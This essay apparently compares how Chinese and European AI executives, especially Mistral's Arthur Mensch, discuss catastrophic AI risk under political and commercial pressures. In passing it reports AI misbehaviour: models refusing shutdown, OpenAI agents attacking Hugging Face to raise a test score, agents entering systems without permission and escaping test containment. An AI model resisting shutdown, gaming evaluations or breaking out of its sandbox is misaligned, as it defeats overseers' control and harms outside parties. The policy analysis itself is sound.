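In March 2023 Liu called for faster work on Chinese large models, on a platform that was *zizhu kekong*, "self-reliant and controllable". "Controllable" here is mainly about who could cut off the chips and software. Liu had good reason to worry about this, because the United States had restricted exports to iFlytek in 2019. Arcesati noted that "control" in Chinese policy can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The TC260 document that describes models refusing to shut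 down also lists foreign export controls among the risks to AI *anquan*.

In March 2024, Liu asked for a national AGI plan that would include domestic computing power and research on law and ethics. In March 2025, he turned to hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. He feared they would build up online and contaminate the information that people and later models rely on, so he proposed trusted data sources and regular data cleaning.

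TC260's 2026 framework contains a related warning that machine-made data mixed into training sets can accumulate errors and make models worse. Liu's proposal was eighteen months older, but researchers had described the same effect in *Nature* in July 2024, so TC260 could have learned of the problem without Liu.

Other executives have used these meetings to raise AI's dangers. Robin Li and Pony Ma asked for work on ethics in 2019, and in March 2025 Lei Jun of the phone maker Xiaomi proposed action against AI that imitates people's faces and voices. Fraud and false information already harm people, and a ministry can act on proposals to address them. Loss of control is harder to turn into such a proposal, and a delegate who runs an AI company might not welcome the resulting rules.

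### Obedience, shared belief or lobbying

An executive may repeat an official phrase because the government expects it, because the executive and the government believe the same thing, or because the company helped write it. Samm Sacks of New America observed in DigiChina's forum that officials at the Shanghai conference signalled policy in careful language, and that companies may benefit from aligning with it. Companies can do this without being ordered to.

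Common phrases are weak evidence that an executive is simply obeying the government. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90 percent of executives who simply obey would say "safe and controllable" in a speech about AI, and that 80 percent of the others would too. If we initially put the probability of obedience at 50 percent, hearing the phrase would raise it to only 53 percent (0.9 divided by 1.7). A copied sentence of 63 characters would be much stronger evidence.

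The timing of changes is more informative. If executives were mainly obeying, several of them should have begun to talk about *shikong* (loss of control) soon after Xi did in July 2026. Xu had two months to do so, but three days after TC260's new warning he spoke about the need to speed up. On the same day, Tang announced that Zhipu had built a small loop of recursive self-improvement, which TC260 had just described as a possible loss of control that demanded vigilance. Eddie Wu had presented a self-improving system as Alibaba's goal a year earlier.

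None of the three was defying the government, which also wants rapid development. But they repeated or accepted the parts of the official position that let them build and sell AI, and said less about the part that might one day stop them. I take this as weak evidence that executives don't simply obey the government, because a few prominent speeches are a small sample and executives may speak differently in meetings with regulators.

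There is good evidence that companies have the opportunity to lobby. TC260 thanked Alibaba and Huawei, among others, in the 2025 framework. Its January 2026 draft guide to the safe use of AI names 22 drafting organisations, six of which are technology companies or their subsidiaries: Volcano Engine (part of ByteDance), Kuaishou, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Xiaomi and Ant. In November 2024 Zhou became the first chair of the World Internet Conference's AI committee, which works on standards and international governance. Ren and Yang (2024) noted in *360集团创始人周鸿祎：把握六大应用场景 走专业大模型之路* that he was the only entrepreneur to win such a post.

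Showing that a company changed a particular sentence is much harder. In the 2025 framework, TC260 warned that criminals could turn open models into malicious ones, but it only called for better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others, a remedy Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying. Alibaba publishes many open models and would have liked a mild remedy. But Beijing supports open models for its own reasons, so TC260 might have written the same thing without Alibaba's influence.

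Industry promises may not be independent of the state either. IT之家 reported that a set of Chinese AI safety commitments began covering frontier risks in July 2025, seven weeks before TC260 made preventing loss of control a principle. A state research institute led the work on that text. A company that later repeats the text's wording could be following the government, its industry or its own earlier advice.

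Drafts of the frameworks, with each company's comments, would answer much of this question. If Huawei asked TC260 to add the passage on self-improvement, Xu's calm answer in September would look insincere, but if it asked TC260 to soften the passage, he probably meant what he said. Ministries publish some of their replies to delegates, which could show whether Zhou's or Liu's proposals led to any rule.

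Shared belief is the hardest of the three to confirm from speeches, because an executive who agrees with the government sounds the same as one who is being careful. Private remarks would help, as would spending decisions or an executive keeping a position after Beijing had abandoned it. For example, Zhipu spending the promised ten billion on understanding its models, even if regulators stopped asking about loss of control, would be better evidence of Tang's beliefs than any phrase he shares with Xi.

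## What limits what a Chinese technology executive can say?

No published Chinese rule specifically forbids executives from warning that AI could escape human control. But they need the government's permission to launch products and, in some cases, to leave the country, so they have reason to be careful not to annoy officials. The rules are public, and reporters have described much of what happens in practice, but the effect on what executives say about AI is mostly inferred.

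### Registering a model

Since August 2023, China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have required security assessments and algorithm filings for services that are open to the public and could sway opinion. The Cyberspace Administration runs the process. The measures ban output that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system.

TC260 set out the tests in February 2024. A company draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90 percent of its model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of forbidden questions. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of a sample of questions it should answer, which cover subjects such as China's political system and history.

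These rules cover a model's output, not its developer's public statements. A founder whose next product is awaiting approval still has a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator, but no company is publicly known to have lost its registration over a speech.

Chinese companies may soon also need government approval to publish their models' weights. In October 2026 Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models. Days later an account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The companies could still let foreigners use their websites and apps without this approval.

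### The Party, the state's money and the conference stage

Article 18 of China's Company Law requires companies to provide the conditions for Communist Party organisations to work inside them. Under the Party's constitution, three members are enough to form one. In a private company, the organisation's formal job is to guide and supervise the firm's compliance with the law, not to run the business.

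Executives who are Party members are also bound by its disciplinary regulations, which punish members who "improperly discuss" (*wangyi*, 妄议) the central leadership's major policies. Ren Zhengfei of Huawei is a member, and so is Jack Ma of Alibaba, as the *People's Daily* disclosed in 2018. Because the leadership wants rapid AI development, a member who publicly called for China to slow down might break this rule. A warning about loss of control would be less likely to, because Xi has given the same warning. This is an interpretation of the rule, as there is no known case of the Party applying it to remarks about AI.

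State shareholders have a more ordinary kind of influence. State-owned China Mobile is iFlytek's largest shareholder, with about a tenth of the shares. In 2021 a fund backed by the internet regulator bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got one of its three board seats. A similar fund took 1 percent of an Alibaba media subsidiary in 2023, the *Financial Times* reported. A director can see a company's plans and object to them, but no public evidence shows that any of these directors has vetted a speech. State customers may matter more to a firm like iFlytek, which sells to schools, hospitals and local governments and could lose contracts without explanation.

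The state also controls most of the places where an executive might speak. China's 2022 list of restricted industries bars private capital from gathering news and from holding forums in the field of news and public opinion. Ministries and local governments organise the World AI Conference in Shanghai and have run the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, so officials can influence who speaks. Even so, Chen Deli of DeepSeek was able to give his bleak forecast about jobs at Wuzhen.

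### Permission to travel

The travel limits began as advice. *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025), a Reuters summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report, said that in early 2025 the authorities told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. Those who travelled had to report their plans first and tell officials afterwards what they had done and whom they had met. Liang Wenfeng declined an invitation to the Paris AI summit that February, though the report did not establish why. GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel* described warnings from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang, but no formal ban. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reported that DeepSeek staff began handing in their passports in March.

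By May 2026, leading AI professionals at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval before going abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) reported that in September the government extended the requirement to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, even for short trips. Both reports relied on unnamed sources.

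Under a State Council regulation in force since 15 September 2026, ministries can stop a citizen from leaving China for breaking export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives the Chinese text with an edited machine translation. The lawyer Ning Zhou noted in *China's new exit and entry regulation* (2026) that such a ban has no fixed time limit, and that officials may keep it secret from the person concerned if telling them could affect national security.

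But the regulation adds no general requirement to get approval before leaving the country, as *841 号令深度解读* (宋 and 管, 2026) points out. It allows officials to stop people who have broken a rule from leaving, while under the reported practice even people who have broken none must ask permission. Officials also did not need the new regulation to stop someone from leaving. In March 2026 they reportedly barred the head of Manus, a Chinese-founded AI company that Meta was buying, from leaving the country, according to CISTEC (2026), a Japanese centre for information on export controls. Beijing later forced Meta to undo the purchase, the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA (2026) reported, citing Bloomberg.

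Officials reportedly feared that experts would reveal secrets abroad, or that Washington would detain them as bargaining chips. Any effect on what executives say about AI risk is probably a by-product. Executives who rarely travel meet fewer foreign reporters and safety researchers, and those who must account for every meeting will probably be careful about what they say.

Another clause in the regulation could affect speech more directly by allowing exit bans of six months to three years for citizens whose illegal acts abroad endanger "national security and interests". HRIC (2026), a human rights group, stressed that embassies and provincial governments make that judgement. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that such activities "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted" (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).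 Chong added that outsiders will learn how China uses the power only once there are cases.

### Jack Ma's speech of October 2020

The best-known criticism of regulators by a Chinese technology founder was about finance. On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma spoke at the Bund Summit in Shanghai to an audience that included some of the country's top regulators, according to The Asset. Ma had co-founded Ant Group, the payments and lending company behind Alipay. The night before the speech, Ant had set the price for what Ma called the largest share listing in human history.

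Ma spoke in Chinese, and the newsletter Interconnected published an unofficial English translation. He called the Basel Accords, international rules meant to keep banks from failing, a "seniors club" that treated the illnesses of old financial systems, and said China's system was young. He said regulators were removing all risk from their own departments and making the whole economy riskier, and that no one should use "yesterday's way to manage the future". He accused banks of a pawnshop mentality because they lent against collateral instead of using data, as Ant did, to judge who would repay. He cited Xi Jinping twice in support, and said he felt able to speak freely because he was basically retired.

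The speech was popular, and Mowbray (2020), in *Trending in China*, recorded a hashtag that translates as "Jack Ma dares say it". On Monday 2 November the central bank and three other regulators summoned Ma. On Tuesday the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing, two days before trading was due to start, and the Hong Kong half of the $35 billion sale stopped too. Fortune (2020) called the suspension a shock. In its *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd*, the exchange cited the meeting with regulators and changes in financial regulation, and did not mention the speech.

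Regulators also had a reason to stop the listing that didn't depend on Ma's speech. On the day they summoned him, they published draft rules that would make an online lender provide at least 30 percent of each loan it made jointly with a bank. Ant's prospectus showed that only about 2 percent of the lending it arranged was on its own books. On a joint loan of 10,000 yuan, Ant might have had to put up 3,000 yuan instead of about 200. The rules would have made Ant a very different company for investors, even if Ma had never given the speech. But the *Wall Street Journal* reported that month, citing unnamed officials, that Xi had personally decided to stop the listing after the speech angered senior leaders. Regulators may have been planning the rules for some time, and the speech may have determined when they acted.

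Ma then disappeared from public view. By 4 January 2021 the press was covering his absence, under headlines such as RealClearWorld's *Where Is Jack Ma?* (2021). He reappeared on 20 January, 88 days after the speech, in a video for rural teachers. He spent long periods abroad before returning to China in March 2023. There is no public evidence that the authorities detained him. Zhou Xin's *Jack Ma makes rare speech at Ant Group's 20th anniversary* reports that in December 2024 Ma addressed Ant for the first time since the halt and predicted a future driven by AI. Two months later he attended Xi's meeting with leading entrepreneurs.

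Jack Ma publicly criticized Chinese regulators while Ant Group, the company he founded, still needed their approval for its stock market listing. Ten days later, the listing was suspended. Even if the speech was only part of the cause, other executives had good reason to avoid doing the same. Ma had already retired as Alibaba's chairman, which counts against the idea that Chinese business leaders can speak freely once they have left their posts.

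However, the case is poor evidence about whether executives can warn of AI catastrophe, because Ma argued that officials worried too much about risk. The equivalent in AI would be a founder who called TC260 outdated and demanded fewer safety tests. Someone who warned of loss of control would be asking for the caution that Ma attacked. Eric Xu came slightly closer to Ma's position in September 2026, when he mildly objected to government interference, and Huawei has suffered no visible penalty.

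Executives may still have drawn a broader lesson from Ma's experience than the facts support. Someone who decides to say nothing memorable will also avoid giving warnings that officials might have welcomed.

### Which topics seem safe?

The table ranks topics by how safe they seem for people at Chinese companies to discuss. "No visible penalty" is a weak test, since an official can complain privately. Blank cells mean there is too little evidence to judge.

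| Topic | Raised with no visible penalty | Apparent penalty | How safe it seems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost jobs and misuse | Chen Deli on jobs, November 2025; Lei Jun on faked faces and voices, March 2025 | None known | Safest |
| Loss of control in general terms | Zhou Hongyi, March 2023; Tang Jie, July 2026 | None known | Fairly safe, probably more so since Xi's speech |
| A slower national pace | | | |
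| Criticism of state or military uses of AI | | | |
| The Party's own role | | Ren Zhiqiang, 2020, not about AI | Least safe |

Jobs and misuse rank slightly ahead of loss of control because executives have raised them at official events and in formal proposals to the government. They have made fewer remarks about loss of control.

No serving head of a Chinese AI company seems to have asked China to slow down, so we can't tell what would happen to one who did. Zhang Ya-Qin, the former president of Baidu, signed a call in October 2025 to prohibit developing superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. But Zhang is now a professor, and the call was addressed to the whole world. Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek called the AI race cruel but opposed slowing down.

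The evidence on military uses is no better. Kai-Fu Lee's 2021 warning was about autonomous weapons in general, so it does not show what would happen to an executive who criticised the Chinese army or the police's use of face recognition.

The best evidence on the Party's own role comes from outside AI. Ren Zhiqiang, a retired property executive and Party member, wrote an essay in early 2020 that attacked the handling of the pandemic and described an unnamed leader, evidently Xi, as a clown. That September a Beijing court sentenced Ren to 18 years in prison for corruption. The charges did not include the essay, but the timing makes it reasonable to infer a link. StratNews Global reported that in early 2025 Xi told the Politburo to give "top priority to defending the country's political security." In official Chinese usage, "political security" includes protecting the Party's hold on power.

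These limits probably keep part of the debate about catastrophic risk out of public discussion. One fear about superintelligence is that whoever controls it could rule permanently. A Chinese founder can say this about a company, and several have warned of monopoly, but saying it about the Party would be far more dangerous.

### When the state gives the warning itself

Political limits alone cannot explain why executives say so little about loss of control, because Xi and TC260 have both warned of it. People close to the government also discuss catastrophe openly. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) examines the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents China in talks with foreign AI safety institutes. Its leading figures include former vice foreign minister Fu Ying and computer scientist Andrew Yao.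 Singer and colleagues judged that the association's experts seem genuinely concerned about catastrophic risk and that its claim to government support is credible.

Talking about catastrophe has brought these people status. A founder who did the same after July 2026 would be agreeing with the president. If the founder still says nothing, the more likely explanation is that they have commercial reasons or aren't very worried.

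The argument is weaker when a warning would have consequences in China. Singer and colleagues thought that Beijing backed the association mainly to gain a part in global discussions, and that the government's immediate priority was still innovation. A professor who speaks for China in Paris about loss of control asks nothing of Chinese industry, but a chief executive who said that the company's next model might be uncontrollable would be inviting regulators to intervene, and one who called for a slower pace would be questioning the government's priorities. Political limits therefore probably explain little of the silence about loss of control in general, but they may explain much more of the silence about slowing down.

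### Why silence is hard to interpret

Self-censorship is hard to measure because what people decide not to say leaves no record. Suppose 4 out of 20 founders warn publicly about loss of control. The public record would be the same whether only those 4 were worried or 16 were worried and 12 of them kept quiet.

Penalties are also an unreliable guide to what executives can say. If everyone avoids a topic, nobody is punished for raising it, so a lack of punishments can mean either that the topic is safe or that people are too frightened to raise it. The blank cells in the table are therefore not evidence of either.

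Researchers can estimate self-censorship among ordinary citizens with a list experiment. They give one group a list of harmless statements and another group the same list plus a sensitive one, and ask each person only how many they agree with. The difference between the groups' averages estimates the share of people who agree with the sensitive statement, without revealing any one person's answer. Robinson and Tannenberg used this method in an online survey in China in 2019 and found that support for the regime was about 25 percentage points lower than when they asked directly. But the method needs hundreds of respondents, and China has perhaps a few dozen relevant founders and chief executives. Results for the public are also weak evidence about these executives, who have much more to lose.

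Because there are so few people, comparing what one person says in different settings would be more useful. Private remarks rarely become public, and DeepSeek's investors will probably hear fewer of them after the July 2026 leak. Comparing a founder's remarks at home and abroad would also help, but the travel limits have made that harder since 2025.

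## Why do Mistral and other European companies reject warnings of catastrophe?

Arthur Mensch, the co-founder and chief executive of Mistral, can travel and criticise his government without permission, and he has spoken about AI's dangers many times since 2023. He has consistently rejected American warnings of catastrophe, but his reasons have changed. By September 2026, he was describing a danger that sounded a lot like the one that worried his American competitors.

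### Rules for uses, not for models

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, mainly covered how AI was used. For example, a company that sold software for screening job applicants would have duties, whatever model the software ran on. After ChatGPT came out, the European Parliament also wanted duties for the developers of general-purpose models. Mistral, founded in spring 2023, lobbied against this. Cédric O, a former French junior minister for digital affairs, was one of its advisers and shareholders.

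In November 2023, Mensch compared AI models to programming languages in a post in English on X. He argued that governments ban malware but don't regulate C, a language it can be written in. If the law held the sellers of finished products responsible for safety, he said, those sellers would look for safe models and developers would compete to supply them. That month, France, Germany and Italy proposed that model developers follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. Mistral may have influenced the French position, but France also had its own reasons to want a national AI company, and Germany had a start-up to protect, Aleph Alpha.

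The argument works well for a hospital that buys a model to sort patients, because the hospital can test the product and patients can sue if it harms them. But it works badly for catastrophic risk, because rules for sellers don't apply to a terrorist who downloads a model to plan an attack. They also don't cover an agent that breaks out while its developer is still testing it, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. The comparison with C is misleading too, because a programming language can't write malware on its own.

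In December 2023 EU negotiators agreed to regulate both uses and models. Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its developer must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. A developer that publishes the weights can skip some paperwork but still has these duties.

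A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (piece of a word) in the training data. A hypothetical model with 40 billion parameters and 45 trillion training tokens would need 6 × 40 billion × 45 trillion operations, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵, just over the limit. The calculation doesn't include how the model is used, which was Mensch's objection.

### The letter of July 2025

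In an open letter in English on 3 July 2025, the heads of more than forty European companies, including Mistral, Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked the European Commission to "stop the clock" on the AI Act. They proposed a two-year delay to the duties for high-risk uses and to the duties for general-purpose models, which were due to begin on 2 August. They complained that the EU's rules were unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex, and said a delay would show that Europe was serious about simplifying them.

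The Commission refused the next day, and the duties on models began on schedule. The companies had more success with the duties on high-risk uses, which the Commission proposed postponing in November.

The letter was about cost and confusion, and someone who feared extinction could have agreed that the rules were badly written. But a delay would have postponed the only part of the Act that deals directly with catastrophic risk. A week after the letter, Mistral said it would sign the EU's voluntary code for the duties in that part. Mensch does not seem to have thought that regulation was the biggest challenge for AI in Europe, judging by the headline of an interview with him that *El País* published on 12 March 2025.

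### From "creating God" to "negligence"

Mensch told the *New York Times* in April 2024 that "the whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God" and that, as a strong atheist, he did not believe in AGI. Hogg (2024), in *Millennial boss of French OpenAI challenger*, noted that Mensch also wanted light regulation in Europe, which might partly explain why he dismisses the danger.

At the AI summit in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, Mensch told *Le Monde* and the radio station France Inter that talk of extreme risks was mostly a distraction tactic. "Those extreme risks are still science fiction," he said, in the English version of *Le Monde*'s article, *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence* (2026). He thought the real near-term danger was AI's influence on how people think and vote, and pointed out that the people warning of extreme risks owned the tools that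 have this influence.

On 8 June, Mensch discussed systemic risk in public with Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the best-known people warning about AI. The French Institute of International Relations (Ifri) hosted the event, *AI and Systemic Risks*. Two days later, franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026) reported that Mensch had accused his American competitors of "marketing de la peur" (fear-based marketing). He said OpenAI and Anthropic wanted regulation only to stop others from catching up.

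On 29 September, after that month's call to slow down, Mensch called the American debate "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors" in an English-language interview with CNBC's Annette Weisbach. He said companies needed systems to contain AI agents, because agents with many tools can "do things that you do not expect". He said Mistral supplies its business customers with systems for monitoring agents. CNBC reported that Mistral had no plans to slow down. Slashdot's *Mistral CEO Says US AI Safety Debate Masks Competitors' 'Negligence'* (2026) reproduces much of CNBC's report.

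These accusations are not entirely consistent. In February the accusation was that the warnings drew attention away from a different danger, in June that they were a way to block competition, and in September that they covered up bad safety practice. The September accusation makes sense only if the systems are dangerous when handled badly. Many accounts of loss of control begin with an agent doing unexpected things with powerful tools. Mensch had not accepted those accounts, but he was no longer treating the whole subject as science fiction.

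### Is extinction implausible?

Mensch's joke about God is a weak argument, because AGI in the usual sense doesn't require divine powers. But in the same 2024 interview he said AI was coming faster than earlier revolutions, in more like two years than ten, and that workers urgently needed to retrain. His use of "still" in February 2026 leaves open the possibility that the extreme risks could become real later.

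Yann LeCun, the French computer scientist who left Meta and founded AMI Labs in Paris, made a better case at a Meta event in Paris in June 2023. He said people who fear that AI will take over the world are projecting human nature onto machines. He argued that people often want to dominate because evolution shaped them that way, but that intelligence alone doesn't create this desire, and engineers can choose what a machine is for.

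The best reply is that an agent can do harm without wishing to dominate, if more access or computing power would make its task easier. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face to get a better test score. Giving an agent a harmless goal is therefore not enough, because it can pursue that goal in a harmful way.

That incident is evidence against LeCun's reassurance, but it fell far short of human extinction, and nobody has observed the steps that would lead from one to the other. Estimates of the risk rest largely on judgement. *L'appel d'un ingénieur pour ralentir le développement de l'IA* (Saillofest, 2026) reports that a leading Anthropic engineer put the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next few years above 10 percent. Hinton made a prediction that is easier to check. He expects a "Chernobyl" of AI by the end of 2027, a huge failure of the electricity supply or the banks,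 according to *Et si le monde se portait mieux sans IA ?* (Loupia, 2026). If nothing like that happens by then, Mensch will have a stronger case.

Some Europeans who have run AI companies side with the Americans. Connor Leahy was chief executive of the London start-up Conjecture when he wrote *The Compendium* (2024) with Gabriel Alfour and other colleagues. It argued that the race to build AGI would lead to human extinction unless people stopped it. Conjecture was small and did not train frontier models. Demis Hassabis, who is British and built DeepMind in London, signed a statement in May 2023 that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Google owns DeepMind, so Hassabis is not a European competitor worried about American dominance, but his views suggest that which company a person works for matters more here than being European.

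People can also agree with Mensch that extinction is implausible and still want to prepare for it. With 8 billion people alive, a 1 percent chance of extinction amounts to an expected 80 million deaths. Mensch gave no probability in any of these interviews, so it's hard to tell whether he thinks the risk is 1 percent, which would justify a lot of caution, or one in a billion, which would justify very little.

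### Do the warnings protect the leaders?

Many Europeans responded to Amodei's essay by questioning his motives. *Europe’s AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown* (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, 2026), a Reuters article from 18 September, collects their reactions. Mistral said in a statement that "some incumbents are using this moment to consolidate their market position" by pushing for rules that would favour them. It added that the risks had already been clear for months.

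Raphael Auphan, chief operating officer of the Swiss privacy company Proton, told a Paris technology event on 16 September that the American position was "totally self-serving" and meant to keep customers dependent. Ben Brooks of Black Forest Labs, a German start-up, feared that arbitrary thresholds would discourage open innovation near the frontier. The French finance minister, Roland Lescure, said the leaders clearly had an interest in making everyone behind them slow down. Daniel Abbou, who heads Germany's AI industry association, called the debate irrelevant for European companies, saying they first needed to catch up.

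These objections, like Mark Zuckerberg's reply to Amodei, were mostly about who would set the rules and who would gain from them, and they are reasonable. Amodei wanted an exemption from competition law so that leading developers could agree on safety measures. Kristian Kersting, a professor at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Reuters that if a few large companies define what is dangerous, pick the inspectors and escape competition law, the result is no longer genuine regulation. *L'IA hors de sa boîte* (Pajot, 2026) also discusses the risk that the industry would capture its regulators.

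Safety rules can hurt small companies even when nobody intends it. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that testing and outside evaluators cost each developer €50 million a year. A developer with annual revenue of €500 million would spend 10% of it on compliance, while one with €50 billion would spend 0.1%. American developers could also make money from fear of AI. Dotan, Weber and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger* that OpenAI and Anthropic could profit from selling tools to defend against AI attacks.

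A warning can be true even if the company that gives it stands to profit. A company that sells smoke alarms benefits from warning people about fires, but fires are still a real danger. To judge the danger, we need to look at the evidence for it, and consider the speaker's motives only when deciding how carefully to check that evidence.

The motives are also less clear than Mensch suggested. The day before his CNBC interview, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet the company's safety standards, according to *'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026). Cancelling a product costs sales and gives competitors time to catch up. But Anthropic's warnings evidently didn't put investors off. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that it raised more than $81 billion in its stock-market listing on 19 November, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

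The day before that listing, more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, published a statement about the risks Anthropic was taking. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns on extreme risks, led the effort. If people warned of catastrophe mainly to protect the leading companies, it would be odd for so many of them to attack one of those companies just before it sold its shares.

Mensch has a commercial interest too, because a slowdown would hurt Mistral, which is trying to catch up, and strict rules on large models would cost it money. He may be right about his competitors' incentives, but his own are also a reason to be careful with his reassurances.

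Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, a French-American company, wrote on X that it was time to accelerate, not slow down. He thereby rejected the part of Amodei's plan that preserves the leading AI companies' lead, but he endorsed the part that makes companies easier to inspect by putting independent evaluators inside them. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, so he had good reason to want better checks.

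### Is careless deployment the real danger?

By the time of the CNBC interview, Mensch could point to several incidents to support the charge of negligence. One was the attack on Hugging Face. In another, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government website without permission. Constantin also recalled Anthropic's disclosure, in July, that on three occasions Claude models had got online while being tested and entered an organisation's real systems. Better isolation might have prevented all of these incidents.

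If carelessness is the main problem, companies can fix much of it without slowing down. They can give an agent fewer permissions, record what it does and stop it when it behaves strangely. A bank that lets an agent read customer accounts but not move money removes one danger, however clever the agent is. These precautions are useful for the AI systems that most businesses already use.

However, several of these failures happened inside the companies that spend the most on safety, and some happened during tests. A customer's monitoring system can't stop an agent that escapes before the developer sells it. Containment may get harder as agents improve, which could explain why OpenAI and Anthropic could not contain their agents with all their staff and money. In that case, the problem is partly speed, as Amodei argues. Mensch could answer that his competitors were bad at containment, but Mistral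 has not yet had to contain a model as capable as theirs.

Open weights create a further difficulty, because users can run a downloaded model without Mistral's monitoring, just as they can run DeepSeek's without its filters. Mensch himself told a French commission of inquiry that modern models can orchestrate cyberattacks, find weaknesses and suggest ways to exploit them. According to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France*, he also claimed that Mistral's own models could find the same weaknesses as Anthropic's Mythos.

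Mensch was arguing that France did not need Mythos, and he may have overstated what Mistral's models can do. But if he was right, criminals can use Mistral's published models to look for those weaknesses too. His 2023 argument that the law should not regulate models looks weaker after that testimony, because a company that deploys its model carefully can still do harm if it also gives the model to careless or hostile people.

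### Is concentrated power the larger threat?

Mensch has warned about the power of large technology companies for longer than he has talked about negligence, and he has better evidence for that warning. In 2024 he said Europe could not safely trust American competitors to set the rules for AI. At the Delhi summit, he warned that a few technology giants could gain too much geopolitical leverage and urged countries to build their own AI infrastructure, according to a summary by the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026).

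Four months later, users outside the United States lost access without notice to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The American government had issued a directive citing national security, according to the French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The council said Europe needed to prioritize reducing its digital dependence. If a French hospital had built its emergency service around one of those models, a decision in Washington could have shut down that service through no fault of the hospital's.

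Mensch made the economic side of the argument in "Build or surrender", an essay he posted on LinkedIn on 15 October 2026. He wrote that leaving frontier models to the United States and China would be "a fundamental mistake". He said that Europe already pays American cloud and software providers more than €260 billion a year, and that the owner of a closed model decides what it costs, how it can be used and which versions stay available. Five days later he said on a European talk show that Europe would get "leftovers" if it stopped building frontier models.

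Jarek Kutylowski, chief executive of the German translation company DeepL, agreed. "We need our own models, and we need the whole value chain of AI," he told Politico, as quoted in *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). He gave the example of software engineering, where some of the money companies used to spend on salaries now goes to AI models. If all the models are American, that money leaves Europe. His argument was economic, and he did not say in these remarks whether he fears loss of control.

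Other European leaders, including Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and the head of the legal-software company Legora, think Europe can gain more from using frontier AI than from building it. Using it would be cheaper, but after June 2026 it is hard to argue that Europe could count on access.

The best reply to Mensch is that concentrated power and loss of control can both be serious, and that reducing one may increase the other. More companies at the frontier would make it harder for any one of them to control what people read or how they vote. But more companies would also be racing, and there would be more places where an agent could escape. Amodei's plan has the opposite problem, because a few companies that agree on a safe pace also gain power over everyone else.

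How to weigh these dangers depends largely on how soon loss of control could happen. If it is decades away, Europe can build its own models now and worry about it later. If it could happen within a few years, a European company that joins the race makes an agreement harder to reach just when one is most needed. Mensch's priorities make sense if, as he thinks, the extreme risks are still science fiction, but people who think loss of control could come soon will probably disagree with him about Mistral.

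A government ordered the cut-off in June 2026, and a French government could put similar pressure on Mistral, so a Polish or Portuguese customer who bought from Mistral would still not be fully independent. Open weights offer better protection, because neither Mistral nor France could disable a copy that a customer had already downloaded.

### What Mistral sells, and to whom

Mistral's customers give Mensch a practical reason to talk more about independence than about catastrophe. Berthelot and Bergen (2025) wrote that Europe once had several plausible competitors to OpenAI and Google but now had only Mistral. Governments that want a European supplier have few alternatives, so Mistral gains when they worry about Washington. The Next Web reported that after the June cut-off, Mistral's new marketing chief thanked "Anthropic and the US government" for showing why Mistral was in such an interesting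 position.

Open weights are also part of Mistral's offer. Fortune (2025) reported that by March 2025 Mistral was presenting itself as the most open of the companies that publish their models, although it had also released several closed models and had drawn criticism for a partnership with Microsoft. In July 2026 Mensch urged businesses to choose open models, saying that closed providers keep their customers' data and compete with them. Stan (2026), in *Mistral CEO*, observed that this advice promoted Mistral itself. In October, Euronews' *What to know about Mistral's new model* (2026) described the company's latest release as a bet on European sovereignty.

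As Mistral's chief executive, Mensch sells models that nobody can switch off, so he is badly placed to warn that people may one day need to do so. This doesn't prove that he hides his real opinion, since he may have founded an open company because he thought the extreme risks were exaggerated. But if he changed his mind, saying so in public would hurt his business.

Mistral also needs a lot of money. It raised its €3 billion on 8 September, four days before Amodei published his essay (Soufi, 2026, *Arthur Mensch, el joven racionalista*). Investors had just paid for a chance to catch up, and Amodei, whose company was ahead, was now proposing that everyone slow down. Mensch told CNBC that the American lead was "not extremely large" and that Mistral's next model would narrow it very significantly. A month later, Mistral scored less than half as much as the leader on the revised Artificial Analysis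 index.

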